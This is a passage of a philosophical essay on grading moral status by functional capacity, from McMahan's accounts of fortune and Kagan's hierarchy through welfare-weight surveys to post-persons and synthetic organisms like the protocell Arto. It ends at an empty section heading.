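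Harman's reply shows that her principle is consistent, but it doesn't make the lifetime peak a workable way to rank newborns. Killing a newborn would harm her, yet if someone did kill her, her lifetime peak would give her a score of 1. Harman avoids this result because she doesn't grade status by capacity. She now holds that a living being has moral status if it is ever conscious, and a newborn who dies tonight has already been conscious. Her doctoral thesis, *Moral Status* (2003), argues that status doesn't come in degrees and that our reason not to harm a being is proportional to how bad the harm is. The loss of a whole life would then give us a very strong reason not to kill a newborn. Lovering, in *The Ever Conscious View*, finds Harman's position implausible as it stands, but it avoids the problem that a graded version would have.

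The graded version also has the problem that the more an injury lowers someone's lifetime peak, the less the victim counts. Suppose someone gives the newborn a drug that permanently stops her mental development. Her lifetime peak falls from 80 to 1, so the drug harms a being who scores 1. A weaker drug that let her reach 40 would harm a being with a much stronger claim.

A defender could instead use the peak that the newborn would reach if nobody killed or injured her. This gives the right answer about both the killing and the drug. However, she might never reach that peak, so it is a kind of potential rather than her lifetime peak, and the defender has to deal with Tooley's kitten example. The defender also has to decide what to say about the newborn with the infection, who would die this week if left alone but would grow up if treated.

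### McMahan on fortune

McMahan considered a view he called the Peak Capacity Account, but it is a theory of fortune rather than of moral status. By "fortune" he means how well or badly off a being is relative to some standard for beings like it. A healthy dog has a lower level of well-being than most people, but we don't think of it as unfortunate. We would think an ordinary woman unfortunate if her well-being were no higher than the dog's. McMahan wanted to know which standard we use because he was asking whether justice requires special compensation for people with severe congenital cognitive impairments on the ground that they are badly off.

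The most popular answer is what McMahan calls the Species Norm Account. It holds that a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below the higher levels that the normal capacities of its species make possible. McMahan's main counterexample is the Superchimp, a chimpanzee genetically altered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. After a few years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It is doing fine by the standard of its species, yet it seems to have suffered a terrible loss. McMahan then supposes that Superchimps breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. This raises the species norm, so the account implies that ordinary chimpanzees are now unfortunate, although nothing in their lives has changed.

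McMahan later added that the human norm has changed. Our remotest ancestors may have had minds closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours. If the norm covers the whole history of the species, it has risen since they lived, and they have kept getting worse off long after their deaths. The account also seems to make every baby unfortunate, since babies fall below the norm. We could avoid this by comparing people only with others of the same age, but then we could no longer call the decline of extreme old age a misfortune, because it is normal at that age.

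The Peak Capacity Account compares a being's well-being with the levels open to it at the highest capacity it has achieved, rather than with the norm for its species. This explains why the injured Superchimp is unfortunate, and why a stroke that left Bertrand Russell with the contentment of a dog would have been a catastrophe for him. McMahan rejects the account because of the case of an infant whose brain damage prevents any further development. The infant has never had higher capacities than it has now, so by this standard it has lost nothing.

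McMahan therefore adds potential. On his Native Potential Account, the standard is the highest capacity that a being has achieved or had the native potential to achieve. This includes its present capacities, any higher ones it has lost, and any potential it was born with, even if an injury has since destroyed it. It doesn't include the norms of the species, capacities the being would have had with different genes, or capacities that only outside enhancement could give it. He makes two adjustments. It is worse to lose a capacity than to lose the mere potential for one, so Russell is worse off than the infant. And a healthy baby isn't unfortunate, because it just hasn't had time to fulfill its potential.

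On the invented scale, the standard would be 90 for the person with dementia, 80 for either newborn, and 10 for the person with the congenital disability. McMahan concludes that someone like her isn't badly off just because her capacities are low, though he recognizes that families will find this painful to read. The obvious objection compares her as an infant with the infant who has brain damage. Their minds are alike and neither will develop further, so it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them is unfortunate. McMahan responds that if doctors could help only one, it would seem more important to repair the injured brain than to enlarge the other. Many people won't share this intuition, and he concedes that he can't answer every objection.

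He later defended a similar view called the Intrinsic Potential Account. Smolkin (2017), in *Overall Lifelong Fortune*, argues that it faces many counterexamples, ignores something morally significant, and fails for the same basic reason McMahan gave for rejecting the Species Norm Account. Tooley's kitten suggests a difficulty for any such view. Suppose the kitten gets the injection, but an accident destroys the effect before the kitten learns to think. It never achieved higher capacities and wasn't born with the potential for them, so it seems no worse off than any other kitten. A human infant who lost the same potential would be terribly unfortunate. If the only difference is that the infant was born with the potential, that seems as arbitrary as the difference between species.

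None of these accounts determines a being's moral status. After his stroke, Russell would be far less fortunate than a happy dog, but nobody would infer from this that his moral status was lower or higher. McMahan treats ranking beings as higher or lower as a separate kind of judgment from assessing how well each is faring. Anyone who used his standard to rank claims to protection would have to argue that an infant's permanently lost potential gives it a stronger claim now, not just that losing it was a misfortune.

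### The prime of life and the age curve

We can also give some stages of life more weight without ranking anyone's moral status. Michael Slote argued in *Goods and Virtues* (1983) that what happens in the prime of life matters more to how good a life is than what happens in childhood or old age. A man who was miserable at school and then had decades of happy and successful adulthood has had a good life. If he had been happy at school and miserable for all those decades, we wouldn't say that his childhood made up for it. Because Slote was comparing periods within one person's life, his view doesn't imply that a child counts for less than an adult, or that hurting a child is less wrong.

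*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), by Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes a way to decide who should get treatment, such as an organ transplant, when there isn't enough for everyone. Its "complete lives" system gives priority to younger people who haven't yet lived a complete life and are likely to do so if treated. It also takes into account how many lives the treatment can save, and uses lotteries to choose between people in roughly the same position. In a public health emergency, it can favor people whose work will help to save others.

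Under the proposal, the chance of treatment rises through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then falls. Giving priority to whoever had lived least would instead put newborns first. The proposal favors a 20-year-old over a 70-year-old because the older person has already had many more years of life. It favors the 20-year-old over a baby because years of education and care have gone into a life that the 20-year-old hasn't yet had the chance to live. This second reason is disputable, since a baby has had even less chance to live and isn't to blame for not having been taught anything yet.

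The age curve looks a little like a graph of human capacity, but it doesn't give a brilliant 70-year-old planner priority over an ordinary 20-year-old. Persad and colleagues also deny that they value older people less, since everyone who lives long enough passes through each age. Their curve would help a hospital decide which of two patients gets its only liver, but it wouldn't make killing the other patient any less wrong.

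## Comparing beings of different kinds by functional capacity

A hospital with one liver to give only has to compare people with other people. But if the path through the wood threatens both a dog and an oak, someone has to compare a dog with a tree. To do this, they need a score that applies to both, as well as knowing when in life to measure each.

### Relative and absolute scores

We could score a being relative to its kind, by the share of its kind's full functioning that it has. Vets and doctors often do something like this. A vet can say that a dog's kidneys work at half the normal rate without comparing dogs with people. Relative scores also fit Aristotle's view and the life-form account, which measure a thing against the mature or flourishing form of its own kind.

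A flawless bacterium has 100 percent of the functioning of its kind, while a badly injured human might have 60 percent. If a higher score brought a stronger claim to protection, we should save the bacterium first. Injuring a human would also weaken that human's claim to be rescued. Scores relative to a being's kind are more useful for deciding who needs help, since the human has lost something and the bacterium hasn't. But the score still depends on which kind we choose, because a pug that wheezes on the stairs may function normally for a pug but poorly for a dog.

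We could try to fix this by multiplying each relative score by a value for the being's kind. If humans had a value of 1,000 and bacteria a value of 1, the injured human would score 600 and the bacterium 1. Most people would accept that ranking, but it comes almost entirely from the values we gave the two kinds, and those values are absolute scores.

An absolute score measures how much a being can do, using a scale that applies to every kind of being. When beings have different functions, we need a scale and a weight for each function. Here are some invented scores for two functions, each out of 100.

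| | Regeneration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 90 | 0 |
| Dog | 30 | 10 |
| Human | 20 | 100 |

Let w be the weight we give to reasoning, from 0 to 1, so that regeneration has a weight of 1 − w. A being's total is w times its reasoning score plus (1 − w) times its regeneration score. The oak's total is 90 − 90w, the dog's is 30 − 20w, and the human's is 20 + 80w. The human's total exceeds the dog's when w is above 0.1 and exceeds the oak's when w is above about 0.41. The dog's total exceeds the oak's only when w is above about 0.86.

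| Weight on reasoning | Order, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Oak, dog, human |
| 0.1 to 0.41 | Oak, human, dog |
| 0.41 to 0.86 | Human, oak, dog |
| Above 0.86 | Human, dog, oak |

Most people would expect the last of these orders. To get it, we have to give reasoning more than six times as much weight as regeneration.

The effect of a given weight also depends on how the scales are set. Some flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small fragment. Suppose we made room for them at the top of the regeneration scale by halving everyone else's score, so that the oak had 45, the dog 15 and the human 10. The human would now pass the oak at a weight of about 0.26, and the dog would pass it at 0.75. At a weight of 0.8, this rescaling alone would move the dog from below the oak to above it.

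We can make some comparisons without weights. If a second human scored 20 for regeneration and 60 for reasoning, the first human would score at least as high on both, so no choice of w could rank the second human higher. But for any two of the oak, the dog and the human, each scores higher than the other on one function, so their order depends on w.

### Who chooses the weights

None of the accounts of function ranks one function above another, so none of them determines w. We might weight each function by how much it matters to the being that has it. Then w would be 0 for the oak, which would score 90, and perhaps 0.9 for the human, who would score 92. However, this gives each kind its own standard, so the scores are close to relative ones, and a healthy bacterium would score very high.

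In practice, people are likely to choose w by looking at the results. Suppose someone asks why a human has a stronger claim than an oak, and we reply that the human has a higher total. They ask why reasoning has so much weight, and we reply that otherwise the oak would come first, which is absurd. This argument is circular, because we chose the weight using the judgment it is supposed to support, that humans come first. This circularity is different from the one between an oak's functions and its good, and it would remain even if someone proved that oaks have a good of their own.

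Choosing weights in this way can be reasonable if we start with judgments we are sure of and use the resulting scale for beings we know less about, such as octopuses. But human superiority would then be an assumption of the scale, so the scale couldn't be evidence for it. The scale also might not help much with the other beings. In our example, any w above 0.41 puts the human first, which leaves open whether to save the dog or the oak. To settle that, we would have to add the judgment that dogs come before oaks.

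Taylor attacked the reasoning behind such rankings. People who think humans are superior usually mention capacities that other species lack, such as rational thought. Taylor answered that other species have capacities humans lack, since cheetahs are faster, eagles have better eyesight and monkeys are more agile, and asked why these aren't signs that they are superior to us. Taylor thought that we judge from a human standpoint when we value rational thought above speed. Humans need to reason to live well as humans, whereas a cheetah needs speed to catch gazelles.

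Taylor dealt separately with the claim that humans are morally superior. He thought it was confused to rate a cheetah as morally inferior, because only moral agents can be morally good or bad. Someone could still claim that humans have greater inherent worth, whatever their merits. Taylor compared this to the belief, in societies with a hereditary nobility, that people born into a higher class are worth more.

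This is a good argument against anyone who tries to prove human superiority by listing things humans do well, but it doesn't show that humans and cheetahs are equals. Without a neutral standpoint for comparing reasoning with speed, there is no neutral basis for calling them equal either, so Taylor has to rely on the rest of his biocentric outlook to argue for equality. A critic can also deny that a judgment is biased just because only humans can make it. For example, only humans do chemistry, but its findings aren't true only from a human standpoint.

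### Kagan's hierarchy and Varner's priorities

In *How to Count Animals*, Kagan defends a hierarchy by starting from a view about whom to help rather than from a list of human talents. Many people think that if we can help only one of two individuals, the one whose life is going worse has the stronger claim. A contented mouse is worse off than a struggling person, because even an excellent life for a mouse contains much less welfare than the person's life. If the two have equal status, we should therefore help the mouse. Kagan thinks this can't be right, and concludes that the mouse's claims count for less because it has a lower status.

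There are other ways to avoid the conclusion that we should help the mouse. McMahan's theory of fortune implies that the mouse isn't badly off, because it is doing well by the standard that applies to it. Or we could deny that being worse off strengthens anyone's claim. Taylor would ask why we are so sure that the mouse shouldn't come first. Kagan's argument is better than just choosing a high w, because it shows that human superiority would explain something else we believe about fairness. But it will persuade only people who already share that belief and are unwilling to apply it to mice.

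Kagan holds that moral status rises with psychological capacity. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* gives the example of an elephant and a lizard. Both are sentient, but the elephant is sentient to a higher degree, so its interests count for more than the lizard's comparable interests. Kagan treats rights similarly. Any being with some autonomy has some protection against being sacrificed for the good of others, and the protection gets stronger as autonomy increases.

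Varner, who thought a cat's biological functions gave her an interest in staying indoors, also needed a way to rank interests. In his 1998 book *In Nature's Interests?*, he argues that it is generally worse for a being with desires to die than for a being without them. He also gives priority to the long-term projects that give a person reasons to go on living, which the philosopher Bernard Williams called ground projects. Varner argues that such a project includes many smaller desires, which would go unsatisfied if the person had to abandon it. For example, someone who wants to write a history of her town also wants to visit the archive, interview her neighbors and finish the second chapter.

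Under Varner's priorities, the human ranks above the dog and the dog above the oak, assuming the dog has desires but no long-term projects. Better regeneration might place one oak above another, but it would not normally place an oak above a dog. Varner therefore doesn't need to say how many points of regeneration equal a point of reasoning.

Neither Kagan nor Lloyd is really ranking beings by function. They agreed that Romulus, the dog who has a human mind because of a genetic fluke, should have the status that such a mind would give a human. On the selected-effect account, Romulus's ability to reason has no function, since none of his ancestors survived by reasoning as he does. On the organizational account, it has a function only if it helps to keep him alive, and he might use it mostly to think about music. Kagan wouldn't lower Romulus's status on either ground, because he cares about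 what Romulus can do, regardless of what the ability is for.

Varner gives function a bigger role, because an oak can have interests only through its functions. But function only qualifies the oak for a place in the ranking. The dog ranks higher because it wants things, and the human ranks higher still because of what her projects mean to her. On Varner's view, how well living things function could be used to compare one oak with another, but comparing a plant with a person would require a different measure.

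### Capacity for welfare

We may not need a hierarchy of moral status to explain why we should save a human before a dog, since the human may have more to lose. Jason Schukraft's *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, written for Rethink Priorities, separates moral status from capacity for welfare, which is how good or bad an animal's life can go.

Suppose that a human life can contain 100 units of welfare and a dog's life 20. If the two have equal status, the human's life matters five times as much as the dog's. If the human also has twice the dog's status, it matters ten times as much. Because welfare and status multiply, we should be careful about inferring both from the same fact. A human's ability to plan might make her life richer and also give her higher status, but we would need a separate argument for the second claim.

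Kagan suggests comparing capacities for welfare by asking how much of one kind of life we would trade for another. He wouldn't give up a day as a person for an extra lifetime as a fly. An average human life lasts more than 28,000 days, so he concludes that a fly's life contains less than one ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. Schukraft replies that this comparison is unfair to flies, because humans have much longer to accumulate welfare. If a fruit fly lives for 30 days, Kagan's refusal implies only that a fly's day contains less than one thirtieth of the welfare in a person's day.

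Such thought experiments have other problems. Someone might give up a year of human life to be a sparrow because they have always wanted to fly, which has nothing to do with how well a sparrow's life can go. Schukraft also doubts that these thought experiments can tell us much about moral status. If two animals had equally good lives but different statuses, it isn't clear why anyone would give up more time to live as the one with the higher status.

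Surveys asking people to compare the value of humans and animals have produced different answers. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed 50 readers, whose median answer was that one human is as valuable as 500 chickens, 35 pigs or 5 chimpanzees. One of his commenters repeated the survey with 263 people and got 25 chickens, 5 pigs and 2 chimpanzees. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people to find out why the results differed. Many respondents valued every animal as highly as a human, while many others held that a human was infinitely more valuable or that no comparison was possible. Two natural ways of analyzing the answers each supported a different one of the earlier surveys.

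Schukraft worries that answers like these depend on things that don't matter morally. People tend to favor large mammals with big eyes and to prefer fur to scales. They may also judge animals by their similarity to humans, even when comparing two nonhuman animals. Someone who values a chicken more than a trout might be doing this. If so, the second circle affects the ranking of other animals as well as our own place in it.

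He prefers to divide the question into parts. Researchers would list the features that might affect welfare or status, find a measurable proxy for each, and score animals using the scientific literature. The result might be a table of about 30 features for about 30 orders of animals, which he estimated would take 5,000 to 7,000 hours of work. Comparing animals by order has a drawback, because humans and lemurs belong to the same order, and many people would deny that they have the same status or capacity for welfare.

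Finding good proxies, the measurable stand-ins for features we care about, is even harder. A neuron count doesn't show how an animal's neurons are connected or what it uses them for, though it looks objective, and large animals need extra neurons to move larger muscles and process larger sensory fields. Intelligence tests can also mislead. The biologists Lesley Rogers and Gisela Kaplan mention an experiment in which pigeons did better than humans at recognizing rotated symbols, a task based on a problem from a human IQ test. Dusky titi monkeys and baboons are each clever about getting what they want, but they want different things. Titi monkeys are good at maintaining a pair bond and baboons at dealing with a dominance hierarchy, and Daniel McShea asks how we could compare their intelligence.

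We also have to choose weights again. In our example we had to choose one number, w. With 30 features we would have to choose 29, since those determine the last. The philosopher Jean Kazez illustrates the difficulty with three animals. The bowerbird comes first if artistic ability matters most, the crow if intelligence does, and the wolf if sociability does. She doesn't think the three are tied, only that we don't know how to rank them.

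A sum of weighted scores may also be the wrong formula, because one feature can change the value of another. Honeybees and cows both look after their young, but Schukraft suggests that this might raise a cow's status more than a bee's if cows have a greater capacity for rational choice. The weight on caring for young would then depend on the score for rational choice.

A theory of welfare could supply some of these weights. If hedonists are right that only pleasure and pain matter, a feature should count in proportion to how much it affects an animal's capacity to feel them. Schukraft also proposes giving more weight to features that are important to several plausible theories. This approach avoids circularity because nobody has to choose the weights by checking that humans come first. But the weights still depend on theories about what makes a life go well, and hedonism gives the oak's regeneration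 no weight. Schukraft also warns that being honest about uncertainty in the weights might leave ranges so wide that the table would be almost useless in practice.

The same organization later narrowed the task in its Moral Weight Project. Its researchers assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter who has them, so they left moral status out of the calculation and tried to estimate only how good and how bad each species' experiences could be. Someone who agrees with Kagan would still want to multiply the results by a factor for moral status.

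### Equality among humans

Any scale that ranks a human above a dog can also rank one human above another. If one adult scored 100 for reasoning and another 85, hardly anyone would say it was worse to murder the first. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, distinguishes two problems. The separation problem is to find a morally significant difference between all humans and all other animals. The equality problem is to explain how all humans can be equals when their capacities differ so much.

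John Rawls offered an answer to the equality problem in *A Theory of Justice*. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the center. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property. He thought people are entitled to equal justice because they have another range property, which he called moral personality. Someone has moral personality if they have at least a minimum capacity for a conception of their own good and for a sense of justice. A person with an unusually fine sense of justice is no more entitled to just treatment than anyone else above the minimum.

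McMahan's own attempt, the "threshold of respect" he proposed in *The Ethics of Killing*, was similar. Below the threshold, how wrong it is to kill someone depends on the strength of their interest in going on living. Above it, all wrongful killings are equally wrong, provided the victims are innocent and the killers' motives and intentions don't differ. In the later paper, he lists seven challenges to this view and calls all of them quite powerful.

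Several of these challenges concern the threshold. If self-consciousness and rationality lift someone above it, it is strange that having more of them makes no further difference. Children acquire these capacities gradually, so it is hard to believe that each of us became everyone's equal on a particular day. A threshold low enough to include very young children should also include chimpanzees, and one high enough to exclude all animals also excludes those children.

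Other challenges come from comparing death with lesser harms. It is worse to break someone's leg than their toe, and worse to make them unconscious for a year than for a day. Yet on McMahan's account it is no worse to kill a 20-year-old than a 90-year-old, though the younger person loses far more conscious life. If a runaway train will kill one of them and we can choose which, many people think we may choose the 90-year-old. McMahan asks why the size of the loss should matter in that choice but not when we compare two murders.

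He then tries an account with two thresholds. Beings below the lower one may be sacrificed whenever this would prevent a greater harm to others. Beings above the higher one are equals and have the strongest protection. Between the two, protection grows with psychological capacity, so a child's status rises gradually until it reaches that of an adult. This answers the challenge about sudden change but creates another puzzle. It seems that we may not sacrifice someone barely above the higher threshold for a crowd of beings barely below it, however large the crowd, even though their minds differ only slightly.

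We could give up thresholds and let protection keep rising with capacity. McMahan calls this view elitist and profoundly counterintuitive, and adds that people would abuse it even if it were true. He briefly considers ranking people by moral worth instead. When he asks his students whether to save a virtuous person or an unrepentant murderer who has already served his sentence, they all choose the virtuous person. But he finds it hard to accept that a virtuous person's broken toe should count for more. He doesn't solve the equality problem, and says our commitment to equality seems to rest on "distressingly insecure foundations".

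The objection from disability is harder to answer than the one from comparing two healthy adults. Rawls's minimum might protect someone who scores 85, but some people with severe cognitive impairments may never reach it. McMahan's two-threshold account gives many of them the same intermediate status as animals with similar capacities. Many people see this as a reason to reject the whole method, but McMahan thinks it follows from the fact that there is no relevant capacity that all humans and no other animals have.

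The philosopher Rahul Kumar tries to protect everyone by appealing to human nature. On one reading of his view, every human being either has a capacity for rational self-government or is internally directed toward developing one. McMahan asks in reply where this directedness could be in someone who will never reason. It might be in the genes. If a person has normal genes for brain development but something blocked them, she was in a sense once directed toward reason. If the genes are defective, they direct her brain to develop as it in fact does. If someone had removed the genes before conception, nothing in her would point toward reason, though she would still be human. Kumar's view would then make one impaired person our equal and exclude another because her genes were missing rather than blocked, even if the second person had greater abilities. That seems worse than the result the view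 was supposed to prevent.

Other critics might object to using reasoning as the measure. Philosophers are good at reasoning, and perhaps they have favored their own strengths, as Taylor accused humans in general of doing. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* mentions two alternatives, Agnieszka Jaworska's capacity to care and Thaddeus Metz's capacity to take part in communal relationships. Many people who reason poorly would score well on these, and some dogs might too, but a permanently unconscious person would not. Singer's emphasis on suffering has the same difficulty, because some animals can suffer more than some severely impaired humans, and he concludes that we should put those animals' interests first in such cases. Any capacity that varies among humans will rank some of them lowest, though which ones depends on the capacity chosen.

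### A smaller step at the threshold

Many philosophers answer worries about thresholds by saying that thresholds are vague. We can't say exactly when someone becomes tall, but some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that a vague threshold can still be arbitrary. A threshold is vague if there is a range in which it is indeterminate whether a being has reached it, and arbitrary if we have no good reason to put it at one level instead of another. Replacing a precise threshold with a range doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because we can still ask why the range begins and ends where it does.

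Two ways of justifying a sharp boundary don't work for moral status. The freezing point of water isn't arbitrary, because chemistry explains it, but no law of nature connects a certain amount of rationality with full status. A voting age is partly arbitrary, but people need some rule and can agree on one. Moral status can't depend on a convention that those with power could draw up to suit themselves.

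Basing status on life instead of reason doesn't avoid the problem. Taylor described a teleological center of life partly as something that reproduces its kind and adapts to changes in its environment. But it is unclear why reproduction should count. A mule is sterile, yet it heals its wounds and looks for food, so it would be odd to deny that it is a center of life.

Kagan avoids a threshold by saying that any degree of autonomy gives a being some status. But then either status rises with autonomy, and some humans have more of it than others, or it doesn't, and a being with almost no autonomy has the same status as an ordinary adult. Richard Arneson imagines a being that sets itself just three goals in its life, one per decade, such as having lunch now, and few people would accept this being as an equal.

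The paper's own proposal, the moderate discontinuity view, keeps the threshold but makes it less important. If the threshold is at 5 on some scale of capacity, then on the usual view a being at 4 might have a status of 4, while a being at 6 has a status of 10. On the moderate view, crossing the threshold raises status modestly at most, so any large difference in status must come mostly from how far apart two beings are on the scale. The reasoning is that we could just as well have put the threshold at 4, so we have no good reason to treat these two beings very differently.

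This leads to a dilemma for people who believe both that all persons are equals and that persons are far superior to animals. Suppose a dolphin is just below the threshold, a three-year-old just above it and an adult well above. If the child and the adult are equals, and the child's status is only slightly higher than the dolphin's, then the adult's status is only slightly higher than the dolphin's too. We can put adults far above dolphins only if we also put adults far above young children. The paper keeps equality among persons and gives up the claim that persons are far superior to animals. On this view, we could still prefer a child's interests to the comparable interests of a dolphin, but we couldn't justify harming dolphins for our entertainment.

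A defender of human superiority might reply that a three-year-old's potential already lifts her well above the threshold. This would help with most children, but the dilemma still applies to adults whose minds will never develop further than a three-year-old's. The defender might instead replace the step with a steep slope, so that status rises quickly between 3 and 7 without jumping. But then the three-year-old is on the slope and isn't the adult's equal. The dilemma seems hard to escape for anyone who bases status on a capacity that comes in degrees and thinks every human above the threshold has the same status.

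### Beings who would outrank us

If humans have a higher moral status than dogs because they reason better, something that reasoned much better than humans might have a higher status still, even though the phrase "full moral status" suggests that nothing could. In our example, a person with a drug-enhanced score of 300 for reasoning would rank above the ordinary human for every w greater than 0. McMahan allows that aliens with much greater psychological capacities might have stronger protections than ours.

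A threshold could prevent this. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes DeGrazia's suggestion that status rises by degrees and then levels off at personhood. Allen Buchanan bases the status of persons on the capacity to give each other reasons and respond to them. As *Weak transhumanism* reports, he argued in 2009 that enhancement couldn't raise anyone's status above that of persons. This is reasonable if what matters is being able to respond to reasons at all. But anyone who uses it to rule out superior beings has to explain why greater capacity should raise status among animals but stop doing so exactly at the human level.

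Nicholas Agar thinks that enhancement could create post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ours, and that creating them would be wrong. We normally may not kill one person in a medical experiment to help another, but we might be permitted to kill an ordinary person to help a post-person. Creating post-persons would therefore harm us by making it permissible to harm us in new ways, and Agar expects that nothing would make up for this. He points out that animals of lower status have generally done badly when beings of higher status appeared. For example, the existence of humans has probably been bad for rhesus monkeys.

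Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees that such beings may be possible but questions the comparison with monkeys. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways, whereas humans often mistreat monkeys. Douglas therefore argues that we should compare ourselves with monkeys in a world where humans always treated them as morality requires. If morality required humans to compensate monkeys for any harm, the monkeys in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

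Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left us worse off. He imagines a world with all the sentient animals that exist now but no persons. A godlike observer can add persons, whose lives will often be rich and fulfilling, but who will make the other animals worse off. It isn't obvious that the observer should refuse. If the value of our lives could outweigh the harm to the animals, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the harm to us. We might also create post-persons by enhancing existing people, who could themselves benefit.

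The example is a fair test of whether we accept a ranking only because we are at the top. People may find it easy to approve of adding humans to the world because they are human themselves, and they should at least consider how the choice would look to the monkeys. But our dislike of ranking second is not evidence that we wouldn't rank second. If we had an independent reason to give reasoning most of the weight, that reason would still apply to beings who reason better than we do.

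Post-persons might take priority over us even if they had the same moral status. If their lives could contain much more welfare than ours, they would have more to lose. A rescuer who counted everyone's welfare equally might then save a post-person before an ordinary person, for the same reason that many people would save a human before a dog.

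## Applying functional tests to synthetic organisms and machines

Agar's post-persons would probably be enhanced human beings with ordinary ancestors. Scientists also hope to build living things that have no ancestors, and engineers already build machines that pursue goals and avoid damage. Accounts of function that usually give the same result differ in these cases. An oak has a history of natural selection and a body that maintains itself, so biocentrists can often say that it has a good of its own without deciding which fact matters. A newly assembled cell would maintain itself but have no history of selection, and a car has only the purposes of the people who designed and use it.

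### The bacterium with a synthetic genome

In 2010, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that they had made a bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome. They built a slightly altered copy of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome from simple chemical components, then put it into a bacterium of a related species after removing that bacterium's own DNA. The new cell reproduced and did the other things that bacteria normally do. But the scientists had synthesized only the genome, and the rest of the cell came from a living bacterium.

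Journalists widely described the 2010 bacterium as the first artificial life. Douglas and colleagues call an organism artificial if someone built all its core elements from simple, nonliving chemicals according to a plan, or if it descends from such an organism. The 2010 bacterium qualifies only if the genome is a bacterium's sole core element. Many biologists would deny that it is, because other structures in the cell help to control its development and keep it stable. On this definition, even an exact copy of a natural bacterium would be artificial if someone had built it from scratch, and so would all its descendants.

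The philosopher Christopher Preston thinks synthetic biology departs from evolution because its organisms don't borrow any genetic function from genomes that evolved. Holm replies that this overstates what scientists did in 2010. Most of the cell had evolved, and its genome was a copy of an evolved one, apart from a few "watermarks" the scientists added. Holm suggests that we could regard the genome as a reproduction of the natural one, though with an unusual history, and this seems reasonable. The scientists copied those genes because they had kept earlier bacteria alive, so the selected-effect account can probably give them their usual functions.

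Organisms built entirely from nonliving materials are a harder case. Some researchers are trying to make protocells, simple cells that would assemble themselves from a mixture of chemicals, take in raw materials and energy, and eventually reproduce and evolve. Holm imagines a successful one called Arto, which lives in a petri dish. Its membrane lets in some kinds of matter and keeps out others, and Arto uses part of what enters to maintain the membrane. Damage to the membrane then stops it from controlling what goes in and out, and Arto begins to die.

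If this happened to a yeast cell, we would say that its membrane had stopped working properly. On the selected-effect account, we can't say this about Arto, because no earlier membranes helped Arto's ancestors survive. Varner holds that something is in a nonsentient organism's biological interest only if it contributes to one of the organism's biological functions, and he bases those functions on natural selection. On his view, the damage doesn't set back any interest of Arto's. Varner accepts that some possible living things would have no biological interests and admits that this makes his case for biocentrism only partial.

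Arto's descendants could acquire interests. If they varied in ways that affected their survival, selection would favor some of their traits, and those traits would gain functions. A cell in the hundredth generation might then have an interest in an intact membrane even if it were molecularly identical to Arto. Someone who wanted to protect the later cell for its own sake would have to explain why the deaths of its less successful relatives gave it a good that Arto lacked.

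### Uncertain functions and uncertain protections

The doubt about Arto's functions might give us a moral reason not to create organisms like it. Douglas and colleagues build the best argument they can for this conclusion from their three premises about functions, interests and protections. Natural selection didn't shape an artificial organism's ancestors, so it is uncertain what functioning well would be for it, and therefore what interests and protections it has. People may then underestimate those protections and mistreat the organism, and this risk weakens the case for creating it.

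Douglas and colleagues compare artificial organisms with farm animals such as cows, pigs and chickens, which people bred for food. They suggest that we may treat these animals more harshly than wild ones partly because we think their function is to serve us. The comparison is a little misleading, since we have good evidence that a pig can suffer, whatever we think pigs are for. But it shows how a mistaken belief about function could lead people to overlook an animal's interests.

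Douglas and colleagues use a thought experiment to test whether a designer's intentions determine an artificial organism's functions. They imagine a scientist who builds an embryo with all the characteristics of an ordinary chimpanzee embryo. It grows into an animal just like an ordinary adult chimpanzee, but the scientist made it only for medical experiments. If its functions came from the scientist's purpose, the chimpanzee would function well by being docile and a good model of human diseases. If functioning well were also good for it, then being easy to experiment on would be good for the chimpanzee. Douglas and colleagues find it highly doubtful that we would judge the animal this way, and think we would be tempted to judge it by the same standard as any other chimpanzee.

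However, the selected-effect account bases that standard on the history of ordinary chimpanzees, which the artificial one doesn't share. A defender could borrow the standard from the most similar evolved organism. This would work fairly well for a copy of a chimpanzee, but it would help less the less an organism resembled anything in nature. Even for the copy, it is unclear why the ancestors of other animals should determine what is good for it.

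Their other test involves a "swamp person", who is like an ordinary person except that she came together by chance from the primordial soup. Since she has no ancestors, the selected-effect account implies that her heart isn't for pumping blood and her eyes aren't for seeing. If you discovered that a friend was a swamp person, you wouldn't conclude that she had fewer interests than you thought or that it was less wrong to hurt her. Douglas and colleagues would say the same about a person who grew from an embryo that scientists built from scratch. They conclude that an organism's origin doesn't affect its moral status, which depends on other properties, such as its mental capacities.

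Varner has a partial reply, because he thinks conscious beings also have interests based on their desires. The swamp person wants to go on living and to avoid pain, so she would keep most of the interests that we care about. But one of Varner's own examples raises a problem for this reply. He imagines Jane, who takes vitamin C because she has read that it is good for her. If brain damage later left her unable to understand what vitamin C was, getting enough of it would still be in her interest, which Varner explains by her biological functions. A swamp person with the same brain damage would get scurvy just as easily as Jane. It would be very strange to say that vitamin C was in Jane's biological interest but not in the swamp person's.

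The swamp person is a convincing objection to basing interests on ancestry, but a weak one to basing them on self-maintenance. Her heart pumps blood around the body that feeds it, so on the organizational account it has a function as soon as she exists. A biocentrist can therefore agree with Douglas and colleagues that origin is irrelevant without agreeing that mental capacities are what matter. To support the claim about mental capacities, they need their earlier objection that we have no moral reason to spare bacteria.

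They also point out that uncertain functions are not unique to artificial life. When scientists insert a gene into a crop or combine cells from two species, natural selection has shaped most of the resulting organism but not the final changes. Its functions might come from its last fully evolved ancestor, from the scientists' purposes, or from both. If this uncertainty were a serious reason not to create an organism, it would be as much a reason against ordinary genetic engineering as against building Arto.

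### Life in another material

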